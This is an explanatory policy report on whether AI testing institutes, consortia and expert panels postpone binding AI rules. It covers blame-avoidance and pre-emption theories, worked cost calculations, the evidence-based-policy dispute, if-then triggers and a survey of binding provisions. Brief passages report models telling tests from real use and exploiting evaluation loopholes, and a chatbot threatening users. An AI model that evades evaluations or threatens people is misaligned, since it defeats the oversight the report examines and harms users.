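# Do technical AI safety panels and evaluation consortia postpone binding governance decisions?

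## What these bodies are and what counts as postponing a decision

Since 2023, governments and AI companies have set up several bodies to test AI systems and advise on their risks. Some are government institutes with their own researchers and computers. Others are panels of academics who write a report together, or committees in which company engineers negotiate the wording of a standard. In this report, a "technical body" is any institute, consortium, expert panel or standards committee that tests AI systems, sets methods or gives expert advice. Much of the work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The main tool is the evaluation, a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves.

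Very few of these bodies can impose binding requirements. That takes a law, an order or a court ruling, and people who follow AI policy disagree about whether the technical work helps or delays such rules. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, argued that reviewing a model without consequences is not meaningful oversight, and pointed out that CAISI, the US Commerce Department's AI testing centre, relies on voluntary agreements with developers. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, takes a more favourable view in *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. It argues that a government facing a fast-moving and uncertain technology should first gather information and build the capacity to act, then switch quickly to steering once it knows enough. This approach depends on the government actually making that switch.

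### Five kinds of technical body

The best-known kind is the AI safety institute, a state-backed body that evaluates advanced models, usually without enforcement powers. *From Safety to Innovation* (Iyer, 2024) summarises a comparison which found that the first three, in Britain, the United States and Japan, are all part of government, focus on safety, recruit technical specialists and have very little regulatory authority.

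Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI, which had "Safety" in its name until February 2025) is the best funded of these bodies. It reports funding of £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the government promised a further £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The government also fills the institute's top posts. In July 2026 it moved responsibility for the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that serves the prime minister, according to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*. Two months later the Cabinet Office announced the institute's new vice-chair in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). The institute tests models before and after release, briefs ministers and allied governments, funds outside research and gives away some of its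 testing software.

All of that depends on the companies' goodwill. A parliamentary committee complained in a report that developers deal with UK AISI voluntarily and that the institute has no statutory power, according to IT Pro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*. This weakness showed in September 2026, when Kelly (2026) relayed reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* that the two companies would not give the institute access to new models. It was Anthropic's second refusal in a month.

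In a consortium, by contrast, the members are outside organisations that do the work themselves. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency, convenes the US consortium, which began alongside the American AI Safety Institute. The government renamed that institute CAISI in 2025 and then CAISSI by November 2026. The consortium's first members included Amazon, Apple and Anthropic, but also Bank of America, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO trade union federation and the small testing organisation Apollo Research (NIST, 2024). More than 280 organisations took part. In May 2026 NIST renamed the group the NIST AI Consortium and gave it six task groups, one of which writes "zero drafts", early versions of standards for private standards committees to finish.

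Organisations apply to join the consortium rather than being appointed. NIST screens them and accepts complete applications in the order they arrive. Members contribute largely in kind, and NIST expects them to bring expertise, along with models, data, products, computing infrastructure or meeting space. The consortium produces methods, templates and drafts, but does not judge particular models. The wording that NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* prescribe for members' public statements includes the sentence that NIST does not evaluate commercial products under the consortium. Even a very productive consortium therefore yields nothing that a regulator could act on directly against a named product.

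Expert panels are smaller and write reports. The UN General Assembly appoints the 40 members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, who summarize the research each year with support from the UN secretariat. Panels can also be local and work quickly. Governor Gavin Newsom of California convened a group of experts by executive order in September 2026 and published its recommendations on 18 November. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) lists the proposals, including compulsory independent testing and a power for the state to order the emergency shutdown of a model. These proposed changes to the law bind no company until someone with the authority to enact them does so.

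Standards committees produce technical specifications. CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the joint AI committee of two European standards organisations, writes the standards meant to support the EU's AI Act. National standards bodies send the delegates, whose employers pay much of the cost, which gives an advantage to firms with staff to spare. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) describes standards bodies in general as led by industry and run by consensus. Their standards are voluntary but can become binding if lawmakers refer to them in regulation. JTC 21's standards can come close to being binding. Once the European Commission cites one in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard, and a company that follows it is presumed to conform with the matching part of the law.

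The last kind of body is part of the developer. OpenAI's board created a Safety and Security Committee in 2024, made up of directors and funded by the company. It reviews the company's safety work and evaluations. OpenAI also gave it the authority to hold back a release, which on paper is more power than UK AISI has over the same model.

### Advice and binding decisions

When an airliner crashes in the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board works out why and recommends changes, but it cannot ground aircraft. The Federal Aviation Administration has that power, and it issues directives about particular aircraft types that airlines are legally required to follow. The Department of Transportation must respond to the board's recommendations within 90 days, but it may reject them.

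The board produces advisory findings, which are test results, reports or recommendations that nobody has a legal duty to act on. A binding decision is a law, order or ruling that those it applies to must obey and that an authority or court can enforce. A body's name is a poor guide to which of the two it issues. The US Congress has created more than 160 temporary commissions since 1989, and Straus (2023) notes in *Congressional Commissions* that they usually have no power to carry out their own recommendations, whereas regulatory commissions typically have administrative authority.

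An advisory finding can travel a long way without changing its legal nature. On 30 November 2026 UK AISI published a letter from its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). The same day, as WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* recounts, Burnham told a committee of lawmakers that the institute believes, without being certain, that AI capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them. A warning from a government's own specialists, repeated by the prime minister in Parliament, is about as weighty as advice gets. It obliged no company to do anything. (Anthropic announced that day that it was delaying the next stage of its newest model's development by six weeks, but that was the company's own choice and the company could reverse it.)

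The Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* summarises a committee report that proposes dividing responsibility for AI risk. Ministers would decide which risks society should accept, UK AISI would supply the evidence, and a new regulator would enforce the result, with powers to pause training or forbid a release. This division is useful outside Britain too, because it separates the value judgement about how much risk is acceptable from the measurement of that risk. More testing can improve the measurement but cannot by itself settle the judgement, so a minister who says that the tests must come first may be avoiding the decision.

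Two bodies don't fit the distinction well. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, evaluates models as a safety institute does but also enforces the AI Act, which makes it an outlier in the Centre for Future Generations' comparison. OpenAI's committee can stop a release, but its authority comes from the company. Unless a regulator or court has separately made that arrangement enforceable, the committee's decisions are internal instructions, and the company can revoke its power.

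### Four outcomes that look alike

Suppose a government announces on 1 March 2030 that developers will have to put every frontier model through outside safety tests before release. It promises to pass a law by 1 March 2031 that imposes this duty from 1 January 2032. The same day, it sets up a panel to work out what the tests should be. There are real examples of each way such a promise can go wrong.

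| Outcome | Law passed | Duty applies | What developers must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| As promised | 1 March 2031 | 1 January 2032 | Pass outside tests before release |
| Rule adopted later | 1 March 2033 | 1 January 2034 | Pass outside tests before release |
| Rule adopted on time, applied later | 1 March 2031 | 1 January 2034, after an amendment | Pass outside tests before release |
| Weaker rule | 1 March 2031 | 1 January 2032 | Publish a summary of their own tests |
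| No rule (displacement) | Never: the government withdraws the bill on 1 February 2031 | Never | Nothing, though they may join the panel's voluntary testing scheme |

If the panel is the cause, both rows that end on 1 January 2034 count as postponement, because the binding decision is made or takes effect later than it would have without the technical body. The public waits equally long in either case, but the political situations differ considerably, because a law that has already passed takes effect unless somebody acts to stop it, while a bill has no effect until somebody acts to pass it. Developers therefore have a reason to prepare for the law.

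The weaker rule is easy to miss because it arrives on schedule, so a study that looked only at dates would count it as a success. Displacement means that a technical body or voluntary scheme takes the place of a binding rule, which the government then drops. It can be hard to recognise while it is happening. Someone looking at the invented country in the summer of 2032 would see no law, and could not tell whether it was late or abandoned unless the government had said. The outcomes can also combine, and a law may arrive both late and weak.

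### Why delay is hard to prove

Postponement, as defined above, is the time between the date a rule would have taken effect had the technical body never existed and the date it did take effect, and only the second date can be observed. A missed date alone is therefore not enough to count as postponement.

Whether the panel delayed the law depends on what would have happened without the panel, which the dates alone can't show. The law applies from 1 January 2034. If it would otherwise have applied from January 2032 as promised, the panel delayed it by two years. If the ministry was short of lawyers and would have needed until 2034 anyway, the panel caused no delay. If parliament would never have voted for a testing duty that nobody knew how to carry out, the panel made the law possible.

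Comparing countries does not solve this problem, because the same motive can produce both the panel and the missing law. A government that is reluctant to regulate but under pressure to act will find a panel attractive because it is cheap, looks serious and binds nobody. In the United States in 2026, for example, President Trump has dismissed the need for international guardrails and wrote in September that the only control AI needs is a strong and smart president. The federal testing centre gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Closing it would do little to bring a federal AI statute closer, so the presence of a testing centre and the absence of a statute are little evidence of the centre's effect.

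Alarm can mislead in the opposite direction, by making testing appear to lead to legislation. In Britain, the extra money for UK AISI and the Commons committee's call for a bill came within weeks of each other in the autumn of 2026, after security incidents involving OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. Testing budgets and demands for legislation rose together, but that correlation alone doesn't show that testing leads to laws. There are also very few cases to compare. Iyer counted seven jurisdictions with some version of a safety institute in October 2024, and they differ in nearly everything else that affects whether a parliament legislates.

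Timing also makes it hard to tell whether a commission caused a delay. Straus records the complaint that Congress often forms commissions to take difficult decisions out of its own hands. If the complaint is fair, the decision had already stalled when the commission was formed. The commission may then have prolonged the delay by giving everyone a respectable reason to wait, or it may have had no effect on it.

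### Four questions for every case

No government has regulated AI both with and without a technical body under the same conditions. The next best thing is to ask the same questions about each case and see how far the answers support the same conclusion.

1. Was a binding decision promised or scheduled?
2. Did those responsible cite unfinished technical work as the reason to wait?
3. Did a comparable rule that did not depend on such work move sooner?
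4. Was the decision made in the end, and in what form?

A promise or schedule can roughly stand in for the date that nobody can observe. A date set in statute is a better stand-in than an intention stated in a party manifesto, such as the British Labour Party's in 2024 to introduce binding regulation for the companies that make the most advanced models. Even a statutory date may have been unrealistic from the start. Where nobody promised anything, there may have been no decision to postpone, whatever one thinks of the government's inaction.

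Stated reasons for a delay connect it to the technical body, which a missed date alone cannot do, but they are also the easiest evidence to fake. A minister can more comfortably say "the standards are not ready" than "the industry objected", and both may be true. A statement is stronger evidence if the technical work really was late, and if the minister set a new date that depends on its completion.

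The comparable rule is the nearest thing to a control group. Suppose the invented law also obliges developers to report serious accidents to the government within three days. That duty needs little more than an address for the reports. If accident reporting starts on 1 January 2032 as planned and only the testing duty slips, the unfinished tests are a plausible cause. If both slip by two years, the cause is something broader, such as lobbying or a change of government. The control is imperfect because rules that need no technical groundwork also tend to cost companies less, so they meet less resistance.

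Finally, the outcome of the decision determines the case's row in the table. The main risk is classifying a case too early. A proposal that was still before a legislature in December 2026 may yet lead to a late law, a weak law or no law, so the case counts as open until the legislature acts or the sponsors give up.

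## Reasons to expect delay, and reasons to expect the opposite

A minister may appoint an AI panel as an excuse to do nothing or to get help with a bill. Political scientists and economists have theories that fit each case. Most of these theories were developed for older subjects (public inquiries, pollution, business investment), so whether they apply to AI depends on which of their premises still hold.

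### Protection from blame

Voters notice losses more readily than gains, so politicians who know this often care more about avoiding blame than earning credit. On AI, they can be blamed whether or not they regulate. A strict rule angers developers and anyone who fears losing ground to a rival country, while a refusal to regulate looks terrible after an accident. Appointing experts looks like action and offends almost nobody. According to this argument, a minister will therefore appoint experts and postpone the decision, preferably until a successor takes office.

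*If They Get It Right* (Sulitzeanu-Kenan, 2006) collects ways a public inquiry might help the British minister who sets it up. It can take the subject out of day-to-day politics. It can allow time for anger to fade, an election to pass or ministers to change jobs. It suggests that the minister shares the public's concern and so can't be one of the culprits. It can also block rival investigations by Parliament or the police.

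He then tested whether appointing an inquiry makes people hold the minister less responsible. Two online experiments with 474 British citizens did not support the claim. Inquiry reports also carried no special authority, since people found them credible when they found the conclusions acceptable. In survey experiments, Miller and Reeves (2022, *Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*) found that elected executives who accepted blame during a crisis kept more public support than those who deflected it.

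That weakens the theory less than it might seem, because Sulitzeanu-Kenan's experiments did not test whether panels buy time, which is the advantage that matters most for postponement. The experiments used questionnaires, which measure opinions and not what parliaments spend their time on. Politicians may also appoint panels because they believe panels protect them, whether or not that is true. Evidence from Chile fits this. *Strategic Use of Ad Hoc Commissions for Blame Avoidance* (2026) found that Chilean governments between 1990 and 2022 appointed expert commissions more often when disapproval of the president was high and critical events were frequent. They did so less often when events were severe or dragged on, apparently because handing a real crisis to experts carries its own political risks.

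If AI follows the Chilean pattern, we would expect governments to appoint panels after a steady run of minor scares but to respond differently to a disaster. The Chilean study only explains why commissions appear, though, and a government can appoint one for cynical reasons without delaying anything. The British inquiries are also an awkward comparison because they examine a past event for which the minister may be responsible, whereas most AI panels consider harms that haven't happened, so there is nobody to shield from blame yet. The blame theory probably fits AI panels best in the weeks after an incident.

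### Voluntary restraint that forestalls a law

Companies can delay binding rules, or displace them entirely, even if no minister wants that. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled how this works for pollution. In their model, firms first decide how much to clean up voluntarily. The public sees the result and decides whether to organise and lobby for a law. If it does, the firms lobby against the law. Finally, the firms produce and sell under the resulting rules. Organising takes time and money, and the firms can exploit that.

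Pre-emption, the use of voluntary restraint to head off a law, works best against a public that could win a law but would find it expensive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a law would be worth 10 to the public and the campaign for it would cost 4. The public then stands to gain 6 by campaigning. If the firms voluntarily offer measures worth slightly more than 6, the public has no reason to campaign, and the firms avoid a law that would have cost them more. If the campaign cost 10 or more, the firms would not need to offer anything. If it cost almost nothing, they would have to offer nearly as much as the law would demand, and they might prefer to risk the legislature passing it.

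Maxwell and colleagues studied 17 toxic chemicals whose release no American regulation limited at the time. Emissions of these chemicals fell by 40% between 1987 and 1992. Releases per dollar of goods shipped were lower in states where more people belonged to conservation groups, which the paper uses as a measure of how seriously firms took the threat of regulation. This supports half of the theory, that firms restrain themselves when they feel threatened. The regressions measured emissions, not legislation, so they can't show the other half, that this restraint prevents a law that would otherwise have come. *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?* addresses that half with experiments on whether voluntary schemes reduce the demand for rules.

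In the model, pre-emption can leave both the firms and the public better off than a fight over a law would. The public accepts the voluntary offer only if it is at least as good as what a campaign would bring, and everybody saves the cost of lobbying. But the voluntary measures in the model are binding, for instance because the firms have built them into their factories. AI companies' promises seldom are. A developer can stop sharing its models with a testing institute whenever it likes, as OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly did with UK AISI. If the public gives up a law in exchange for such a promise, it may end up with neither the law nor the voluntary measure.

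*Private Politics and Public Regulation* (Egorov and Harstad, 2017) models timing directly and includes activists and boycotts as well as a regulator. In the model, the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. None of this modelling includes a technical body. An institute or consortium could plausibly make firms' voluntary offers easier to believe, since outsiders can see that government scientists are involved, and firms could then satisfy the public by offering less. Whether that happens depends on what the public learns from the institute, and that information can also hurt the firms.

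### How a panel can bring a law forward

For example, from 1987 a federal law required American manufacturers to report their releases of several hundred toxic substances, and the Environmental Protection Agency published the first figures in June 1989. Campaigners no longer had to collect the data themselves. In the model, this made organising easier and so increased the threat of a law. Maxwell and colleagues cite studies which found that the reporting firms' share prices fell on the day of publication, and that the firms with the largest falls later cut their emissions by more than others in their industry. Maxwell and colleagues acknowledge that how much of the overall decline in emissions the disclosure caused is unknown, because there are no figures from before it.

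An AI institute could make campaigning easier in the same way if it publishes its findings, but not if it reports confidentially to ministers or only to the developer. For this mechanism, the publication policy therefore matters more than the quality of the tests.

A panel can also help legislators with drafting. A law on dangerous models has to specify which models it covers, and the usual criterion has been a threshold for the amount of computation used in training. Bommasani, Arora and colleagues (2024), in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, criticize the thresholds in the EU's AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI for lacking solid evidence. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, defend such thresholds, but partly because nothing better may be workable until governments have agencies that can evaluate a model's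 risks well. Both positions imply that competent evaluators would make a better law possible.

Some panels set out to supply such material. In June 2025, a working group of academics that had engaged with Governor Newsom of California published its advice in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Such advice speeds up a law only if a lack of technical knowledge is delaying it. If there aren't enough votes to pass the law, a well-drafted threshold will remain a recommendation.

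The state also gains expertise of its own, but the obvious objection is that governments give their experts so little power. *Delegation versus Communication in the Organization of Government* (Ludema and Olofsgård, 2006) offers an explanation that doesn't rely on bad faith. In its model, a firm considers a project that will pay off only if the government later supports it, say with a subsidy. Before the firm invests, the government wants to give support only if the cost to the public is below some limit, such as 6. Once the firm has sunk its money, the government cares about the loss and will pay up to 10. The firm foresees this and invests in projects the government never wanted.

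One remedy is to hand the decision to an agency that cares less about the firm's profits and will stick to the limit of 6. The paper shows that the government can often do as well by keeping the decision and taking such an agency's advice. The agency slants its reports, and the government, relying on them, acts as strictly as the agency would have. This stops working when the agency's preferences are so far from the government's that the government no longer believes the reports. A government that is very prone to relent therefore does better to delegate the decision. Uncertainty about future politics favors keeping it, because a government can ignore an adviser when public opinion changes.

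AI governance is closely analogous to the situation Ludema and Olofsgård analysed. A government may sincerely intend to block a dangerous AI model, then relent once the developer has spent billions of dollars on it. A strict institute with no legal powers may be enough if the temptation to relent is mild, but their theoretical model implies that a regulator with its own authority is better if the temptation is strong. Advisory status could therefore have been a reasonable hedge in 2023, when nobody knew what rules they would want, but a poor arrangement a few years later.

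### When waiting is cheaper

Delay is sometimes reasonable. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) explains that a firm facing an irreversible investment with uncertain returns should generally require more than a positive expected profit before it commits. Waiting lets the firm see how things turn out first, and economists call the value of being able to wait option value. A regulation that costs a lot to introduce and is hard to undo resembles such an investment.

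But the harm may also be irreversible. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) weighs the two kinds of irreversibility in its discussion of climate policy. Waiting can be best if scientists learn quickly and the climate changes slowly, but early action is worth paying extra for if learning is slow and dangerous tipping points may come fast.

This report's own calculation, which uses invented numbers, illustrates the same trade-off. A rule has a one-time cost of C and stops a harm of h a year. The harm is real with probability p, and each year a panel has probability q of settling whether it is real.

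If the government acts now, it pays C whatever the truth turns out to be. If it waits, the panel takes 1/q years on average. Should the harm be real, the public suffers h in each of those years and the government then pays C anyway. Should it not be real, nobody pays anything. The expected cost of waiting is therefore p(h/q + C), and this is less than C when

C(1 − p) > ph/q.

The left side is the expected saving from not adopting a rule that may prove unnecessary, and the right side is the expected harm to the public in the meantime. Let C be 10, p be 0.3 and h be 10.

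| | Fast panel (q = 1) | Slow panel (q = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait | 1 year | 4 years |
| Expected saving, C(1 − p) | 7 | 7 |
| Expected harm during the wait, ph/q | 3 | 12 |
| Total expected cost of waiting | 6 | 15 |
| Cost of acting now | 10 | 10 |
| Cheaper course | Wait | Act now |

The two cases differ only in how quickly the panel works. With these numbers, the break-even point is a q of about 0.43, or an average wait of about two years and four months. Anyone who defends a panel by pointing to scientific uncertainty therefore also needs an estimate of how soon the panel will resolve it, which governments rarely publish.

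The calculation assumes that the rule works fully, that its cost can't be recovered and that there is no discounting, so that a harm in four years counts as much as one today. It also assumes that the panel gets the answer right and that the government then acts immediately. The result depends heavily on that last assumption. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* cites a warning from the business literature that a string of decisions contains a real option only if, among other things, there is a meaningful later decision to make. If the government will do nothing after the panel reports, the public bears the harm indefinitely, just as it would if q were zero.

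Governments can also choose something between waiting and committing. A company can run a limited pilot, which costs something but teaches it more than standing still. For dangerous technologies, *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) distinguishes learning by doing, which comes from building more advanced systems, from learning by waiting, which comes with time. Going more slowly now keeps open the option to stop later if the news is bad. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) cites the economists Koh and Sanguanmoo, who found that a speed limit that adapts to what society learns gives the best worst-case guarantee. But a speed limit is itself a binding decision, and someone would have to make it before the evidence was available.

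### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In September 2024, days before California's governor vetoed the AI safety bill SB 1047, Bommasani and sixteen co-authors published a call for evidence-based AI policy. They wrote that if policymakers pursue "highly committal policy", the evidence of the risks should meet a high standard, and that significant legislation without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. In the meantime, they wanted more research on risks, more transparency from developers, a system for reporting harmful incidents and perhaps a registry of capable models.

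Casper and colleagues replied that this kind of argument, even when well intended, can deprive regulators of the evidence they are waiting for. They objected in part that nobody could say when the demand had been met. Bommasani and colleagues had proposed milestones such as a taxonomy of risks and research on how much danger AI adds beyond that of existing technology. Casper and colleagues found these easy to agree with but too vague to use, and pointed out that a public database of AI risks, with a taxonomy, already existed when the appeal was published.

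The general worry about endless evidence is that a government says it will regulate when the evidence is good enough, but doesn't say what would be good enough. Evidence about a future harm can always be disputed, and each new generation of models lets people say the last study is out of date, so the government never has to act. Industries facing rules on tobacco, acid rain and the ozone layer used the lack of proof in this way. Casper and colleagues also observe that five of the seventeen signatories of the 2024 appeal had company affiliations that were not disclosed in the document. (It later carried a general note that some authors had unlisted affiliations.) The affiliations are a reason to read the appeal with care, but they don't affect whether its argument is sound. The problem is the unstated standard, which a government can fix by saying what evidence would be enough.

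A second complaint is that the evidence available to panels is incomplete and may be biased. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, the company never published a report on what had gone wrong. Some harms are much harder to measure than others, and an unprecedented disaster produces no data until it happens. Much AI research also comes from the companies that rules would affect, or from academics they have funded. A panel that relies on this material could wrongly report that all is well. The calculation above doesn't account for this error, which would let the harm continue with no rule expected.

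The reply by Casper and colleagues distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food regulation, banning an ingredient is substantive and requiring a nutrition label is process. Casper and colleagues accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry process rules, because these produce the missing information.

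They list 15 goals to that end. One is a government institute that studies risks and evaluates systems. Most of the others would require developers to register frontier models, assess their risks, let an independent party assess them, keep records of security measures, computing power and shutdown procedures, monitor models after release, and report serious incidents. Authorities would see the full documents, and the public would see a redacted version. Courts could compare one developer's paperwork with another's, and whistleblowers would have legal protection.

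In terms of the calculation, Casper and colleagues' point is that disclosure duties raise q, the panel's yearly chance of an answer. With the slow panel, the loss is 15 from waiting and 10 from acting now. Suppose a disclosure duty adds a loss of 1 and doubles q from 0.25 to 0.5. The total loss from waiting is then 10, the same as from acting now. If the duty raises q to 1, the total falls to 7 and waiting is clearly better. So a government can have a good case for delaying the more burdensome rule but no case for delaying the disclosure duty. How far a given duty raises q is an empirical question, and they offer no estimate.

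They do answer two objections. Some complain that the duties are burdensome, but the large developers, they say, have already promised to do many of them. They also respond to the fear that disclosure will lead to stricter laws, saying that if it does, it will be because the information persuaded people.

Bommasani's position has since moved closer to theirs, or at least become more explicit. He and 19 co-authors published a follow-up in *Science* in July 2025. In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Top Scholars Call for Evidence-Based Approach to AI Policy* (2025), he described its main idea as using policy to speed up the production of evidence, so that governments are not "paralyzed" by the lack of it. He called for more openness from companies, incentives for outside testing before release, and legal protection for independent researchers. He also acknowledged that people have used the demand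 for evidence to block regulation. The two camps still differ in emphasis, but by 2025 neither defended a panel that waits for companies to volunteer information.

The case for patience on substantive rules remains serious. AI systems change quickly but evidence about their effects arrives slowly, which creates what Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, call the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers who act too early may entrench measures that don't work or even do damage, and those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed. More than 100 experts helped produce the report, which recommends no particular policy.

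Acting early can be worse than waiting if the rule might fail. Suppose that, in the slow-panel example, a rule written today has an even chance of being useless, perhaps because it regulates the wrong feature of the models. The government finds out only when the panel settles the question, and then pays another 10 for a rule that works. Acting now has an expected cost of 17.5, against 15 for waiting, which reverses the earlier result. With these numbers, waiting is better whenever the chance of a useless rule is above one in three. The calculation also understates the risk of acting early, because it assumes the government can replace a bad law immediately. Laws acquire defenders, and a useless one may also persuade people that the problem has been dealt with.

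None of this settles whether governments with institutes go on to impose the light duties. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions on 15 goals, one of which was having an institute. Britain had its institute but had met none of the other 14 goals, even partly. The EU also had a suitable body, and had wholly or partly met 13 of the other 14. The EU shows that testing and rules can go together, though a critic could still take Britain as a case of testing in place of rules. The comparison doesn't give the dates needed to tell whether an institute came before or after the decision to legislate.

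### Triggers agreed in advance

Both camps in the dispute have reason to like plans that specify in advance which conditions would trigger which policies. Bommasani and colleagues ended their 2024 appeal by proposing a blueprint that matches possible conditions, such as a specific capability or a demonstrated harm, to policy responses. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, pointed out that this closely resembles the "if-then commitments" that researchers such as Holden Karnofsky and Paul Christiano had been developing, under which safeguards Y must be in place if a model has capability X.

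Karnofsky's example is a model that could stand in for an expert adviser on making chemical or biological weapons. If tests show that a model can do this, its developer may release it only if even a determined user would reliably fail to get such advice, and must store it so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to steal it. The restrictions never apply if no model shows the ability, so people who disagree about whether the danger is real can still agree on the rule. This kind of trigger also addresses the worry that a government could keep asking for more evidence, because the government has to say beforehand what evidence would be enough.

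A conditional law also saves time. Transformer warned that if legislators start only after a model has crossed the line, and then need another 24 months, they may be too late. If the fast panel in the illustration still answers after one year and any law takes two years to pass, a government that starts on an unconditional law today faces an expected cost of 16, because the law certainly costs 10 and the public may suffer two years of harm before it takes effect. Waiting for the panel before starting has an expected cost of 12. Starting today on a law that applies only if the panel finds the harm to be real has an expected cost of 9, and the panel causes no delay because it reports while the legislature is still at work.

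Much depends on who enforces the trigger. Companies can adopt if-then commitments voluntarily, governments can require companies to write commitments and keep them, or governments can write the conditions themselves. Transformer preferred the second option because it thought companies would break voluntary promises under competitive pressure, but that nobody yet knew enough to write specific capabilities and safeguards into law. The latter judgement applies the high evidentiary standard to the contents of the trigger, and it could postpone a legally fixed trigger just as it could any other rule.

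A trigger also depends on tests that detect the capabilities they are meant to measure. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. The trigger's condition would then be met without anyone knowing. A developer that runs its own tests has an obvious incentive not to test too thoroughly, which is a practical argument for giving the testing to a state institute with a legal right of access to the model.

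## Which technical findings have legal consequences

A test result obliges somebody to act only if a law attaches a duty to it. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) looks for such duties in the European Union and 19 other jurisdictions. It calls them "AI middle powers" because none hosts a frontier developer, though all have some influence as markets or rule-makers. By outside estimates, no developer headquartered in any of them, including Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations by 30 July 2026. California's law uses that threshold to define a frontier model. The sample excludes the United States and China, so it does not cover CAISI, which has no statutory authority, or the audit duties in some American state laws.

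### How the mapping works

Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators in June and July 2026. They found 101 documents that defined general-purpose AI (or a recognised type of it, such as generative AI) or contained rules aimed at dangers specific to such AI, for example a model that escapes human control or helps someone make a biological weapon.

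They then split each document into provisions, normally one per section, and sorted these into four areas: assessing systemic risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain uses or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents. This produced 382 provisions. If a completed search found nothing in an area, they recorded that as a result too. They used a language model to draft the coding for most entries, a researcher checked each one against the original text, and outside experts reviewed the findings for every jurisdiction.

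The researchers coded each provision separately for the legal status of its document and for its wording. A ministry guideline under which companies "must" test a model therefore counts as strong wording in a document without legal force. Most of the 94 provisions coded as requirements are outside binding law.

### What is binding

Only 85 of the 382 provisions, or 22%, are in binding law. The EU has 26 of them and Brazil 18, while ten jurisdictions have none of their own. Even 22% overstates how much the law requires of developers. Britain's 12 binding provisions, for example, are all in two statutes, one on online safety and one on crime and policing, and none imposes a duty on providers of general-purpose models. The figures also count sections of text, so a long law with mild duties scores higher than a short one with severe penalties.

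The results for evaluation are more lopsided. Schwab and colleagues found 136 provisions on evaluating models or verifying claims about them, and six are binding. Two of the six set up evaluation bodies without requiring anyone to evaluate anything. The other four do require an evaluation:

- Article 55 of the EU's AI Act makes providers of the riskiest general-purpose models test them.
- Article 30 of South Korea's 2025 framework act also reaches companies that build models.
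- The EU's AI Office must itself assess certain systems built on general-purpose models before they go on sale.
- A Brazilian judicial resolution requires audits of the impact assessments that courts make of their own AI.

According to the paper's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes a binding evaluation duty on a model developer. This conflicts with the paper's discussion of Korea's Article 30, which is more detailed and more reliable.

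A duty to test also does little if nobody has decided what should follow from the result. Most of the 136 provisions name a kind of test without defining failure. Ninety provide for self-assessment, and only 30 allow an independent evaluator. None of the 127 prohibitions in the data takes effect at a set capability threshold. The laws of these jurisdictions therefore contain almost no if-then rules of the kind Karnofsky proposed.

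Fewer than a quarter of the provisions on risk assessment require the assessor to share the outcome with a named authority. A company could therefore find a serious problem, document it properly and have no duty to tell the government.

### Institutes without powers

Eleven of the twenty jurisdictions have a safety institute or an equivalent evaluation body: the EU, Britain, Canada, France, Germany, Switzerland, Australia, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Nearly half of the 144 public bodies named in the documents have some enforcement power, but these are mostly older regulators and ministries. Only four of the 31 AI-specific bodies have enforcement powers: the EU AI Office, two bodies in the United Arab Emirates, and a Kenyan commissioner's office that exists only in a bill.

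Ten of the eleven evaluation bodies in Schwab and colleagues' data lack enforcement powers. The exception is the AI Office, which enforces the AI Act. Schwab and colleagues treat it in several passages as the one evaluation body that can act on what it finds, but they contradict this in their discussion, where they write that no safety or evaluation institute in the data has enforcement powers.

*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability. Under this definition, somebody must be able to observe what a company does, and a competent body must be able to make the company justify itself and impose consequences. A safety institute can help with observation, but it cannot impose consequences. Rost rates the US Food and Drug Administration as strong on all three counts for medical devices that use AI, since it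 reviews evidence before approval and can order recalls and withdraw authorisation. That is one analyst's rating, but the agency does combine technical review with legal power.

A government body can have more influence than its formal powers suggest. A Japanese expert told Schwab and colleagues that companies there treat ministry guidance as an order. In the Emirates, a bank that ignored the central bank's guidance on AI would risk its licence, although the guidance is not formally binding. But both governments can withhold something the company needs, a contract or a licence. UK AISI has much less leverage, which may be why OpenAI and Anthropic could reportedly refuse it access.

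### What the mapping can't show about displacement

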